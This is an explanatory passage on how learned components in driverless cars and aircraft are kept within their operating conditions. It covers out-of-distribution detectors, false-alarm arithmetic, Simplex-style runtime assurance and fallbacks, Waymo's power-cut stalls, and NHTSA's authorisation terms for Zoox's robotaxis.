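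They tested the monitors on recorded logs through a web page, not in flight. On a log from a real drone flight, the monitor reported that the altitude had left its range. The second case was a learned detector of other aircraft. For this case, they flew a simulated Boeing 737, used a script to push its autopilot's targets outside the ODD, and recorded the aircraft's state every 200 milliseconds. They report that checking these logs worked, but give no detection or false alarm rates.

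That omission matters little for altitude, because comparing a correct number with a limit involves no statistical error. The tests show that the translation works, but not that these four parameters are the right ones. The team left out time of day and image brightness, which would clearly affect a camera.

Many conditions aren't numerical. An ODD can exclude cobblestones, but a sensor may be unable to tell them from concrete. Engineers can sometimes define such a condition through measurements, for example by counting rain as light when the drops are small and the rainfall is below 2 mm per hour. For others, such as cloudiness, the system may depend on weather data from an external source. Torens and colleagues conclude that the system can't safely use the learned component if no sensor can tell whether a condition holds, or if the sensor has failed.

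### Two ways to score an unfamiliar input

An out-of-distribution detector calculates a score for each input and raises an alarm when the score crosses a threshold. It doesn't need a list of conditions. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu et al., 2025) describes two common families of detectors, which take their scores from different points in the same network.

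A network that sorts images into classes first summarises each image as a list of numbers called features. It then uses the features to calculate one number, called a logit, for each class. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results.

The first family uses the logits. Its simplest member, maximum softmax probability, takes the highest of the class probabilities as the score:

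s(x) = max_c p(c | x)

Suppose a network distinguishes cars, cyclists and pedestrians. For one image the logits are 4, 1 and 0, which gives a highest probability of 0.94. For another they are 1.2, 1.0 and 0.8, which gives 0.40. A monitor with a threshold of 0.6 accepts the first image and flags the second. Other monitors of this kind use the largest logit instead, or measure how evenly the probability is spread over the classes.

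The second family uses the features. To calculate the Mahalanobis distance, engineers run the training images through the network and record the average features μ_c of each class, along with a matrix Σ that describes how the features vary around those averages. The score of a new image with features e(x) is

s(x) = −min_c (e(x) − μ_c) Σ⁻¹ (e(x) − μ_c)ᵀ

This score is the negative squared distance to the nearest class average, so a higher score means a more familiar image. Σ scales the distance by how much the features normally vary. A deviation of 6 counts as 9 (three standard deviations, squared) if the feature's standard deviation is 2, but as 1 if its standard deviation is 6. Nearest-neighbour methods measure the distance to stored training examples instead of class averages, and the DLR affinity score does something similar with recorded conditions instead of features.

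### How well the detectors work

Researchers usually compare detectors by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen familiar input scores as more familiar than a randomly chosen unfamiliar one. Guessing gives 50 percent, and perfect separation gives 100. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Park, Jung and colleagues, 2026) compares many methods on four standard sets of images, taking the figures for older methods from an earlier benchmark paper. The paper's own best method, FOLD-R, limits unusually strong activations, then measures the curvature, with respect to the features, of a quantity calculated from the logits.

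| Method | Uses | Average AUROC | AUROC on ImageNet-1K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | Logits | 84.4 | 81.6 |
| Mahalanobis distance | Features | 72.5 | 66.7 |
| Nearest neighbour | Features | 86.2 | 82.6 |
| FOLD-R | Both | 87.9 | 88.0 |

Maximum softmax probability dates from 2016, and ten years later the best detector's average score is only 3.5 points higher. The ranking also changes with the images. ASH has the highest score on ImageNet-1K, at 88.7, and the lowest on the small images of CIFAR-10, at 77.4. A company therefore can't assume that a detector with a high benchmark ranking will work on the streets where its system operates.

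How well a detector works depends heavily on how much the unfamiliar inputs differ from the familiar ones. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) reports that a detector built on a model that links images with text has an AUROC of 96.7 for telling ImageNet photographs from pictures of textures, but 84.2 for a set of images that resemble ImageNet more closely. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar set, the detector separates handwritten digits perfectly, but its AUROC is 91.8 for similar photographs of other things. A taxi will meet many close cases, such as a person in a bulky costume. The York survey lists the gap between near and far cases as an open problem.

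Li and colleagues think the problem starts with the features a network learns, before any score is chosen. Training favours features that separate the network's own classes from each other, whether or not they separate those classes from anything else. They trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tried to detect dogs as unfamiliar. The features of dogs overlapped heavily with those of cats, and the Mahalanobis distance achieved an AUROC of 53.7 percent, barely better than guessing. To find out how much a better score could help, they trained a simple classifier on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images, which a real monitor couldn't do because nobody has the unfamiliar images in advance. Even this classifier couldn't fully separate the difficult sets.

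Logits have a different weakness because a network can be unsure about a photograph that shows two familiar things at once, and confidently wrong about a kind of object it wasn't trained on. Li and colleagues tested 14 networks with the threshold set to accept 95 percent of familiar images, and the methods based on logits also accepted more than 60 percent of unfamiliar ones on average. Combining the two families of methods helped only in some cases. Training with examples of unfamiliar images improved detection on most of their tests but lowered accuracy by over 10 percent on altered images of familiar objects, such as noisy ones.

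Li and colleagues argue that these methods test whether the network is unsure of the label, or whether its features are unusual, when they should test whether the input comes from a different distribution. The company, though, needs a safety monitor to tell it whether the detector is about to make a dangerous mistake. An alarm about a confusing but familiar image could be useful for that, while one about a black ceiling is not. Li and colleagues accept part of this, since they would often prefer a network that copes with noisy images to one that flags them. Mistaking a dog for a cat with full confidence is a failure by either standard, because the network is wrong and gives no warning.

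Some changes don't show up in any single input. The York survey mentions a farm robot whose surroundings change as the plants grow. Each image may look normal while the collection drifts away from the training data, so a monitor has to use statistical tests to compare batches of images with the training data. A monitor that checks single inputs has to be fast, because a car, for example, needs the warning before it reaches an obstacle. However, the survey found that very few papers report how long their methods take, and even fewer report the longest they could take.

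### Why most alarms can be false

Even a good monitor will raise mostly false alarms if the system is rarely out of domain. Suppose the taxi is out of domain for 1 percent of its operating time. The monitor catches 95 percent of that time and raises false alarms during 5 percent of the rest. In 10,000 minutes of driving:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Out of domain | 95 | 5 | 100 |
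| In domain | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 590 | 9,410 | 10,000 |

Only 95 of the 590 minutes with an alarm, about 16 percent, are out of domain. Catching all 100 out-of-domain minutes would raise this share to only 17 percent, because the false alarms come from the 9,900 minutes of normal driving. If the company cut the false alarm rate from 5 percent to 0.5 percent, about two thirds of the alarms would be correct.

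A laboratory test can hide the problem because, if half the test inputs are out of domain, 95 percent of the same monitor's alarms are correct. The detectors compared by Park and colleagues also fall well short of the rates assumed here. When FOLD-R's threshold limits false alarms to 5 percent of familiar inputs, it misses about 40 percent of unfamiliar ones. If 1 percent of inputs were unfamiliar, about 11 percent of its alarms would be correct. With the threshold set to catch 95 percent of unfamiliar inputs, it flags about 40 percent of familiar ones, and only about 2 percent of its alarms would be correct at the same 1 percent rate. These figures are only a rough guide because the test images aren't street scenes.

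Adding monitors increases the number of false alarms. If any one of five independent monitors could raise the alarm, and each had a false alarm rate of 5 percent, false alarms would interrupt 23 percent of normal driving. Engineers can require an alarm to last for several seconds before the car acts on it, which removes brief false alarms but delays the response when the car really has left its operating conditions.

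The monitor is still useful, because when it is silent, the taxi is out of domain in only about one minute in 1,900. Whether 495 minutes of false alarms are acceptable depends on what the taxi does during them, since stopping in traffic is much more disruptive than slowing down a little. The York survey describes missed departures as more serious than false alarms in safety-critical systems, but adds that too many false alarms slow a system down and lead operators to distrust it.

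### Rejected photographs in Thai clinics

An early field study of medical AI shows the problems that false exclusion can cause. For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy*, Beede and colleagues (2020) observed a Google system in use at 11 clinics in Thailand. The system looked for diabetic retinopathy, a disease that can cause blindness, in photographs of the back of the eye. It refused to grade photographs whose quality was too low, and in its first six months of use it rejected 21 percent of the 1,838 images it received.

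Nurses took the photographs in busy clinics, most of which had no properly dark room. The system could reject an image for slight blur or a dark patch even when it could have made a confident prediction. The 21 percent rejection rate includes all rejections, and nobody knows how many were unnecessary, since some of the images may have been too poor to grade. The strict standard protected patients from wrong results. But under the original rules, a patient whose photograph failed the check had to see a specialist, often at another hospital on another day, so someone with healthy eyes could lose a day's work. Nurses spent time retaking photographs, and some nurses discouraged patients from taking part.

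Google's team then changed the procedure but not the threshold. An eye specialist reviewed the rejected photographs with the patient's records and decided whether the patient needed to travel. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning in a multisite national screening programme* (Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues, 2022) reports the results of the wider trial. Among 7,651 patients at nine sites, the system caught 91 percent of the cases that threatened sight, compared with 85 percent for the retina specialists who checked the images. Ungradable photographs were still one of the reasons for referring a patient.

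## What the system does when its conditions no longer hold

A fallback is what a system does when its conditions no longer hold or a part of it fails. In the Thai clinics, when the system rejected a photograph instead of grading it, the fallback was to refer the patient to a specialist. A fallback can fail before or after the system reaches its minimal risk condition, which for the taxi is being parked. The taxi may brake so hard while pulling over that the car behind hits it, or it may pull over smoothly but block the exit of a fire station.

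SAE International's J3016 defines the minimal risk condition for road vehicles as a stable, stopped condition meant to reduce the risk of a crash. The taxi outside the fire station could meet that definition, since it doesn't mention obstructing others. An aeroplane in flight can't meet it. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives a safe holding circle as the equivalent for aircraft and a safe orbit for spacecraft.

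### Four responses

A system outside its conditions can restrict what it does, hand over to a person, switch to a simpler controller, or stop. The responses differ mainly in what still has to work:

| Response | Example for the taxi | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict function | Drive more slowly | A learned component that is still reliable enough within tighter limits |
| Hand over to a person | Ask a remote employee whether to cross a junction | Somebody who is free, understands the scene and answers in time |
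| Switch to a simpler controller | Let a short, well-tested program brake in a straight line | A backup that takes over early enough and has sensors it can rely on |
| Stop | Park in a side street | A place where a stationary car does no harm |

Restricting the function disrupts service least but leaves the learned component in control. If the detector misses pedestrians in heavy rain, driving at 15 mph shortens the stopping distance and makes a collision less severe, but the taxi still won't brake for people it doesn't detect.

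Engineers often chain the responses. A driverless taxi might slow down, ask for help, and park if nobody answers. Each later response has only the time and road left over from the earlier ones.

### The Simplex architecture

Of the possible responses, switching to a simpler controller has the most developed theory. The usual design is the Simplex architecture, which *ASTM F3269*, by Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, traces to a 1998 paper by Seto and colleagues. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), it was first meant to let engineers test new controllers on safety-critical systems and update control software while it was running. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* recommends it for learned controllers that nobody can fully verify. The learned controller then has authority only while the conditions that support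 its use hold.

The design has a high-performance controller, which may be a neural network, a simple backup that engineers trust, and a monitor that decides which of them is in charge. Many times a second, the following happens:

1. The learned controller proposes a command, such as "keep accelerating".
2. The monitor predicts the state the vehicle would be in a moment later if it carried out that command.
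3. The monitor checks whether the backup could still keep the vehicle safe from that state.
4. If so, the command goes through. If not, the backup's command replaces it.

Step 3 is stricter than checking whether the vehicle is safe now. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state admissible if it breaks no safety limit, and recoverable if the backup can also keep the system within the limits from then on. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 mph. Its state is admissible because it hasn't hit anything, but not recoverable because no brakes could stop it in time. A monitor that checked only for broken limits would not intervene before the crash.

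The proof of safety is short. Suppose the car starts in a recoverable state. The monitor accepts a command only if it leads to another recoverable state. Otherwise the backup takes over, and by definition it keeps the car in recoverable states. The car therefore never leaves them, whatever commands the learned controller issues, so engineers can retrain the controller without repeating the proof. But the proof assumes that the prediction in step 2 is accurate, the sensors report the true state, and the switch works in time.

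Engineers can calculate the recoverable states in advance, or have the monitor simulate the backup's manoeuvre at each step. Calculating them in advance leaves little to compute on the road, but Hobbs and colleagues warn that it can become intractable for complicated systems. Simulation works better when the surroundings change, but its forecasts are less accurate for longer manoeuvres.

Simulation also makes it possible to use a backup that nobody has verified. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces the advance proof with checks during operation. The backup proposes an escape path, and the monitor accepts it only if the whole path is safe. If a later proposal fails the check, the vehicle can follow the last path that passed. In one of the paper's case studies, neural network controllers sometimes issued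 unsafe commands to groups of F-16 aircraft, but the aircraft did not collide.

### How early the switch must happen

A car's stopping distance shows why the backup has to act before the car reaches its limit. Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second, about 45 mph. Half a second passes between detecting an obstacle and the start of braking, and the brakes then slow the car at 4 m/s². With speed v, delay t and deceleration a, it needs

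d = vt + v²/(2a) = 20 × 0.5 + 20²/(2 × 4) = 10 + 50 = 60 metres

Now suppose that fog cuts the range of its sensors to 45 metres. If a stationary lorry appears at that distance, the car covers 10 metres before it starts to brake, has 35 metres left, and hits the lorry at about 11 m/s, or 25 mph. The highest speed from which it can stop within 45 metres is the solution of

v²/8 + v/2 = 45

which is about 17 m/s, or 38 mph.

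At 20 m/s, the monitor has to make the car slow down as soon as the range falls to 60 metres. If it waits until the range is 45 metres, the car will already have driven some distance without being able to stop in time for what it detects. Slowing from 20 to 17 m/s takes another 24 metres, including the half-second delay.

The boundary also depends on the road surface. If rain halves the deceleration to 2 m/s², the car needs 110 metres to stop from 20 m/s, and with a range of 45 metres it must stay below about 12 m/s. The engineers can have the car estimate its grip as it drives, or assume the worst surface in its ODD and accept slower driving on dry days. The calculation assumes a stationary obstacle, whereas an oncoming car would use up part of the 45 metres.

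### Runtime assurance in aviation

Runtime assurance is the general name for keeping a system safe during operation by monitoring an untrusted part and overriding it when necessary. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), known as F3269, sets requirements for this, mainly for unmanned aircraft. It is meant for functions that lack the usual evidence from aviation's design process, including those based on machine learning.

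F3269 separates two limits. The predefined bounds mark the edge of the safe state, and crossing them means the protection has failed. The trigger threshold lies inside them and marks the point at which the monitor must bring in the backup, which ASTM calls the recovery function. For the car at 20 m/s, a collision would break the predefined bounds, while the threshold is a clear distance of 60 metres plus a margin. If the monitor checks ten times a second, for example, the car can travel 2 metres between checks, so 62 metres would be a better threshold than 60. Designers have to account for every delay from the sensor reading to the end of the recovery.

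F3269 also limits the conditions in which the aircraft may operate. Engineers identify all the operating points at which at least one recovery function has been shown to keep the aircraft safe, then all those at which at least one monitor can detect misbehaviour. The overlap is the system's coverage, and the designer must ensure that the system operates only there. If a monitor works by day and night but the recovery function needs a camera that fails in the dark, night is outside the coverage. The remedy, according to Nagarajan and colleagues, is to develop another monitor or recovery function for the gap or to forbid operation in it. Limits in the monitors and recovery functions can therefore narrow the operational domain even where the learned component performs well.

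This approach shifts some of the burden of proof from the learned component to the monitor, the switch and the recovery function, which all need the level of assurance that the learned function's role would otherwise have required. ASTM advises against using the approach to compensate for a poorly designed function. Such a function would keep triggering the recovery function, and each activation is another chance for something to go wrong.

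The backup can also fail for the same reason as the learned component. A braking program that gets its list of obstacles from the taxi's pedestrian detector won't brake for a pedestrian the detector has missed, however carefully engineers have verified the program. F3269 requires recovery functions to use only data that have passed validity checks, but a plausible list with one pedestrian missing could pass many such checks. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) points out that duplicated computers remain vulnerable to shared design faults, and recommends different algorithms or kinds of sensor. The taxi could, for example, use a radar that triggers the brakes for any solid object ahead, without having to recognise it as a person.

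### Giving control back, and staying out of the way

Once the backup has control, someone has to decide when it should return control to the learned controller. In the traditional Simplex design it never does, according to *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019). The paper's version returns control to the neural network when that is safe and retrains the network on the errors that caused the switch. F3269 allows control to return but includes an instruction to prevent rapid switching back and forth. A car in patchy fog might otherwise brake at 60 metres of visibility, speed up at 61 and brake again. One solution is to require 80 metres of visibility for ten seconds before the learned controller resumes.

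The aircraft system Auto GCAS shows what a backup can do and how much care it takes to make one acceptable. It monitors a human pilot, who is in the role of the untrusted controller. Hobbs and colleagues describe a May 2016 flight in which a student pilot in an F-16 passed out in a tight turn, and the aircraft dived from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. His instructor shouted over the radio three times. Auto GCAS then rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

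Preventing collisions ranked last among the system's three main requirements, after doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot. The system mustn't intervene during landing or aerial refuelling, or when a sensor it depends on has failed, because a sudden climb could cause an accident. One pilot told researchers that a single needless pull-up would probably lead pilots to turn the system off. To set the timing, the developers had pilots fly towards the ground and pull up when they felt they had to. The developers concluded that an intervention wouldn't annoy pilots if it came less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment. Intervening this late leaves very little margin for errors in the terrain map or the predicted path, so both must be accurate.

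### Handing over to a driver

UN Regulation No. 157 sets rules for Level 3 cars that keep their lane on motorways without supervision. It originally allowed speeds of up to 60 km/h, which a later amendment raised to 130 km/h. Before the system reaches its limits, it issues a transition demand, a request that the driver take over. If the driver doesn't respond within ten seconds, the car may begin a manoeuvre to bring itself to a stop. It can begin sooner after a severe failure.

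A car travels 167 metres in ten seconds at 60 km/h and 361 metres at 130 km/h. The system has to drive that distance itself, so it must either predict the end of its domain or be able to drive safely for a while beyond it. It can predict a motorway exit that is on the map, but not a lorry shedding its load 50 metres ahead. The regulation therefore requires the car to handle imminent collisions itself.

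Ten seconds is enough for many drivers to take back control, but not for all. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, asked 26 people in a driving simulator to resume control at their own pace, sometimes while they were reading a magazine. They took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds, and reading made them slower and more variable. Nothing urgent was happening, so some of the slower drivers may have been able to take over sooner. But a driver who has taken the wheel may not yet understand the traffic. A car that hands over after ten seconds still needs a fallback for a driver who takes 25 seconds or has fallen asleep.

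A driverless taxi can hand over only to a remote employee, who usually sends the car guidance instead of steering it. Senator Edward Markey asked the companies about these employees, and a letter from his office reports that standards and qualifications for the job vary widely (Office of Senator Markey, 2026).

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to almost a third of San Francisco and knocked out many traffic lights. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe to proceed. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But so many cars asked for confirmation at once that a backlog formed, and cars waiting for an answer added to the congestion. Waymo eventually suspended the service, had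 the cars pull over and brought them back to their depots in waves.

SFCTA, San Francisco's transport authority, counts more than 1,500 taxis stalled at dark junctions or in traffic lanes, and at least 63 that people had to retrieve by hand. Taxis delayed one ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the power cut. Waymo told the state regulator in January that its cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances", according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). SFCTA's count of at least three vehicles is consistent with that, but even one delayed ambulance can lead to a death.

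The city couldn't easily get help from the company either. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that an emergency dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold on Waymo's hotline for such calls. Dispatchers called it 31 times, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*.

Waiting for a person to confirm is a sensible precaution for one car at one broken traffic light, but the fallback failed because the same cause triggered it in hundreds of cars at once. Testing the fallback one car at a time won't reveal this problem. When Waymo answered the city's questions in March, it had 70 remote operators for about 3,000 vehicles across the country. If each operator could handle one request a minute, 1,500 simultaneous requests would take over 20 minutes, and more would arrive in the meantime.

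Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving vehicle safety, told Fortune (2025) that the incident looked like an "operational management failure", not a software failure in the cars. That seems right if each car did what its designers intended, but the designers also chose a rule that made the cars depend on a limited number of people. The connection to those people can fail too. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) notes that the power cut also knocked out mobile networks, and warns that hundreds of frozen taxis could block roads after an earthquake.

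### What Waymo changed

Waymo apologised at a city hearing on 2 March 2026 and described the changes it had made. Its director of product management said the company can now tell the whole fleet about a regional power cut, so that cars at unlit traffic lights don't need to contact remote staff (ABC7 News, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, 2026). Waymo also gave its hotline staff more training, set up a system for handling the most urgent problems first, and improved its staffing for major incidents.

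Telling the fleet about the power cut removes the shared cause of the backlog. This is probably better than hiring enough people for the worst night of the year, but it also removes a human check. The 7,000 successful crossings are weak evidence that cars can do without that check, because cars could still request help then and presumably did so at the more confusing junctions. To support the change, Waymo would need to show how its cars perform at the junctions where they used to request help.

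Outsiders can't easily judge the rest of the changes. Waymo's representatives wouldn't say how long the stalled cars had blocked traffic or how many extra staff the company had hired. They also didn't commit to connecting the cars' software to the city's notices of areas to avoid. From July 2026, a California law required companies to answer emergency services within 30 seconds. On 4 July, more than 30 Waymo cars got stuck in the only parking area for the city's fireworks and blocked it for hours, according to KQED. The incident suggests that the company had fixed one cause of mass stalling without solving the general problem. It doesn't show that the power-cut update failed, because it involved crowds and traffic rather than dark traffic lights.

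### Emergency scenes

Before Zoox's recall, and four days after the fireworks, NHTSA (2026) sent all developers of driverless cars a letter warning about the cars' behavior around emergency workers. According to the letter, some cars had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, or failed to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire or traffic cones. The agency calls this a "functional insufficiency" and rejects the idea that emergency scenes are rare edge cases. It told developers to work on the problem immediately and to expect meetings about their solutions by the end of the month.

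These failures need different repairs. A car that drives past flares into a fire scene hasn't detected that its conditions have changed, so its fallback starts too late or not at all. Better detection would help, and Zoox intended its software update for smoke to provide it. If a car detects the ambulance behind it but stops in the only free lane, its fallback makes matters worse. That car needs to be able to move out of the way, possibly over a kerb or across a solid line, and its company needs evidence that it can do this safely in conditions its ODD may exclude.

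The letter doesn't specify how fast a car must clear the road. A law firm's analysis (Mondaq, 2026) describes it as a call to action with no binding force or defined performance standard, although NHTSA can still use its enforcement powers. A bill introduced in Congress soon afterwards would require companies to answer an emergency hotline within 30 seconds and to keep their vehicles out of an area within two minutes of an official notice. Such a notice would let a city start the fallback even if the cars' own monitors had missed the emergency. It would be less help in the first minutes of a fire like the one the Zoox taxi entered, when the crews may not yet have told anyone which streets to close.

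## Who grants permission to operate, and how it is changed

A developer declares some of the conditions under which its system operates, and an authority imposes others. The taxi company declared its own limit of 6 mm of rain an hour and can raise it to 8 mm when its engineers think the evidence supports the change. Once the regulator writes 6 mm into the permit, the company has to ask the regulator before raising the limit. Driving in 7 mm of rain an hour then breaches the permit, even if the taxi drives perfectly.

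Authorities also impose conditions that no engineer would put in an ODD, such as a duty to report crashes or to keep staff on call. (Most language models have no such outside authority, so their developers decide on release themselves.)

### Approving a vehicle and authorising its operation

A company can have a legal vehicle and still lack permission to run a taxi service with it. In the United States, manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, which mostly cover equipment and crash protection. Zoox's robotaxi couldn't meet all of these standards because it has no steering wheel, pedals or side mirrors, and its passengers sit in two rows facing each other.

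On 30 July 2026 NHTSA exempted Zoox's vehicle from parts of eight standards, which cover windscreen defrosting, wipers, lamps, rear visibility, brakes, interior impacts, window glass and occupant crash protection (NHTSA, 2026). It granted the exemption on the legal ground that these rules would keep Zoox from deploying a vehicle at least as safe overall as one that complies.

None of the eight standards tests whether the software gives way to pedestrians. Hindustan Times' *No driver, not even a steering wheel* reports that NHTSA's head, Jonathan Morrison, was confident that the vehicle's systems outperform those of a compliant vehicle, but still wanted to make sure that the driving software would "operate appropriately".

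A paid Zoox ride in San Francisco therefore depends on several decisions:

| Decision | Who takes it |
|---|---|
| Which conditions the software is designed for | Zoox |
| Whether Zoox may build and deploy a vehicle without the usual equipment | NHTSA, through the exemption |
| Under what conditions the exempted vehicles operate | NHTSA, through an Operational Authorization |
| Whether Zoox may run a driverless service on California's roads | The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) |
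| Whether Zoox may charge passengers there | The state's Public Utilities Commission |

The federal decisions don't replace the state ones. Levin's *In A First, U.S. Clears Zoox's Steering Wheel-Free Robotaxis For Paid Rides* reports that Zoox planned to charge fares in Las Vegas from August but still needed both California permits.

NHTSA could attach operating conditions to Zoox's vehicles because they needed an exemption. Waymo's modified Jaguars and Tesla's Model Ys don't need one because they were built as ordinary cars with ordinary controls, although they raise the same questions about software. NHTSA is rewriting its equipment standards for vehicles without drivers. Once it finishes, individual exemptions may no longer be necessary, according to NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation*. Newly built vehicles would then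 have no operating conditions either, unless rules for the driving software were ready to replace them. Morrison expects the first federal standards for driving software before the end of the Trump administration.

### The terms for Zoox

The exemption allows up to 2,500 vehicles a year, built between 31 July 2026 and 31 July 2028. These vehicles can still carry passengers after that period, but under NHTSA's *Interim Part 555 Guidance and Enhanced Application Instructions*, they remain subject to the terms of the grant for their whole lives.

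Zoox had 105 vehicles when it recalled their software in July. The exemption allows almost 24 times that many new vehicles in the first year. Under an earlier exemption for demonstrations, NHTSA had barred Zoox from charging fares and required separate permission for every additional vehicle, even one of the same model. From 2016 to 2025, the agency granted research and demonstration exemptions to just over 460 imported automated vehicles across more than 360 projects.

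*NHTSA Signals Flexible Approach to AV Regulation*, an analysis by the US law firm Baker Donelson, summarises the operating conditions, which prohibit the vehicles from operating in adverse weather. "Adverse" weather needs a measurable definition, as does "heavy" rain in the taxi company's rule.

The vehicles may not carry unaccompanied children under eight, because a small child alone in a stopped vehicle may not know how to call for help or get out safely. A condition like this has little to do with how well the software drives, so it belongs with the intended purpose more than with the ODD.

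Trained remote assistants must be available at all times, and Carrier Management (2026) adds that all remote operators must be in the United States. The availability requirement is weak without a staffing number, as Waymo's backlog during the San Francisco power cut showed. NHTSA's guidance suggests that applicants state how many assistants are on duty for each operating vehicle, which would let the agency ask what happens if half the fleet needs help at once.

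Zoox must also report incidents within set times, with crash data, video and police reports. Each month it must report events such as lane departures, traffic citations and disengagements of the driving system. It must publish maps of where it operates and report inappropriate stops on the road. Baker Donelson notes that NHTSA wants these data partly to help it write a national standard.

NHTSA can modify, suspend or revoke the authorisation at its discretion, and it can order every vehicle to stop operating if it identifies an imminent safety risk. The company therefore needs a tested way to clear its whole fleet from the roads. Otherwise the stopped vehicles could block streets, as Waymo's did.

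### How an authorisation widens or narrows

In the past, NHTSA seldom attached conditions to such exemptions, and when it did, it wrote one set for the vehicles' whole lifespan. NHTSA (2025) told manufacturers in a June letter that a single set was hard to write for automated driving because operations change as the technology matures.

NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) describes a two-level replacement. The exemption contains a permanent condition that subjects the vehicles to continuing oversight. Under that condition, the agency issues Operational Authorizations, which contain the detailed terms and can change. It issues the first with the exemption so the company can begin at once. The company can later request new locations, different terms or additional vehicle capabilities, which NHTSA can approve by issuing a modified Operational Authorization.

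This arrangement makes the first decision quicker because NHTSA only has to judge what the vehicles can do now, without writing terms for everything they might do later. A small, slow service in one district can start on evidence about that district. But safety then depends more on later decisions, in which the public has a smaller part. In March NHTSA (2026) invited comments on Zoox's application and on possible terms. NHTSA promises in its guidance to publish each authorisation when it is issued, but the guidance provides for public comment only on the application. NHTSA discusses conditions with the applicant before granting an exemption.

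The only formal route for outsiders is to petition NHTSA to modify or end an exemption, which anyone may do. The agency can modify or end an exemption if it no longer serves the public interest or if the company obtained it with false or misleading information. This process is poorly suited to objecting to the addition of a single new district.

The evidence behind an authorisation also depends heavily on what the company chooses to submit. The guidance suggests that applicants describe their ODD, how the vehicle detects and responds to leaving it, their safety case, and the results of any third-party assessments. It calls this information helpful but does not require it, though NHTSA can ask for more and can reject a poorly supported application. In January 2025 NHTSA (2025) had proposed a separate national programme in which applications would have included independent assessments of companies'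 safety processes, including their safety cases. An outside assessor would be particularly useful here because the agency does not yet have a federal performance standard against which to test the software itself.

### The UN framework and California's rules

On 24 June 2026, the United Nations forum that harmonises vehicle rules adopted a framework for automated driving that centres approval on the driving system rather than on missing equipment. Manufacturers must describe the ODD of each automated feature, including how the vehicle recognises and responds to its limits. They must also present a safety case for the system and show that they run a safety management system, meaning company procedures for finding hazards, assigning responsibility and acting on problems. After approval, they must monitor vehicles in service and report safety-relevant events.

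An authority can check these four elements against each other. Comparing the ODD description with the tests in the safety case can reveal conditions that nobody tested. In-service reports can then contradict the safety case, for instance if vehicles keep leaving the ODD in a way the developer considered very unlikely. The safety management system determines whether anyone at the company responds. NHTSA's guidance mentions all four elements, but describes them as information that might help an application.

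The framework has two legal forms, under UN agreements of 1958 and 1998, and neither bound manufacturers on the day it was adopted. Under the 1958 agreement, countries have six months from official notification to object to a new regulation, and it enters into force unless more than a fifth of them do. A regulation adopted in late June 2026 therefore can't take effect before the end of December, and would normally do so in January 2027. Countries that apply it then recognise each other's approvals. Under the 1998 agreement, to which the United States belongs, a global regulation enters a registry on adoption but applies to vehicles only when a country writes it into national law.

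Approval under the UN regulation covers a type of vehicle. National and local law still determine whether a particular company may run taxis in a particular city.

California regulates the operation of autonomous vehicles directly. The rules its DMV adopted in April 2026 require companies to submit a safety case and let emergency officials impose temporary geofences that vehicles must leave or avoid. The department can also restrict a permit, for example by reducing the number of vehicles or the area they serve, where it might previously have suspended the permit entirely. These smaller steps let it act earlier on moderate problems, when it might hesitate to shut down a service that works well most of the time.

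An emergency geofence narrows the permitted area within minutes, while a permit change takes much longer. Both override the company's declared operational design domain (ODD). A street can meet every condition in a taxi's ODD and still be closed to the taxi for an hour because firefighters need the space.

Congress has moved more slowly. A draft House bill from May 2026 would require a safety case for automated commercial vehicles, including a full description of their operational design domain (ODD), but the law firm Baker Donelson considers congressional efforts stalled for now.

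### When the software changes

A permit usually specifies the conditions in which a system may operate, and these can stay the same when a company changes its software. Suppose the taxi company retrains its pedestrian detector with more footage of rain. Training adjusts numbers throughout the network, so the new version may be better in rain but slightly worse on dry nights. The permit still allows the taxis to drive on dry nights, but the tests that supported that permission used the old version.

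Requiring new permission for every update would avoid relying on outdated tests, but it would also delay safety fixes. Zoox released its software update for heavy smoke 25 days after its vehicle drove into the fire scene. If a regulator had needed two months to review the update, the company would have had to keep the fleet parked or let it drive with a known defect.

The Zoox terms take a middle course, requiring advance disclosure of major software and hardware releases but a modified authorisation for new locations or vehicle capabilities. A retrained detector could therefore enter service after disclosure alone if the vehicles kept operating under the same terms. That is reasonable only if the company repeats the relevant tests on the new version and NHTSA has staff who can judge the results. In its guidance, NHTSA asks companies how they control changes to maps, software and hardware,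 and asks those applying to renew an exemption what has changed since the last one.

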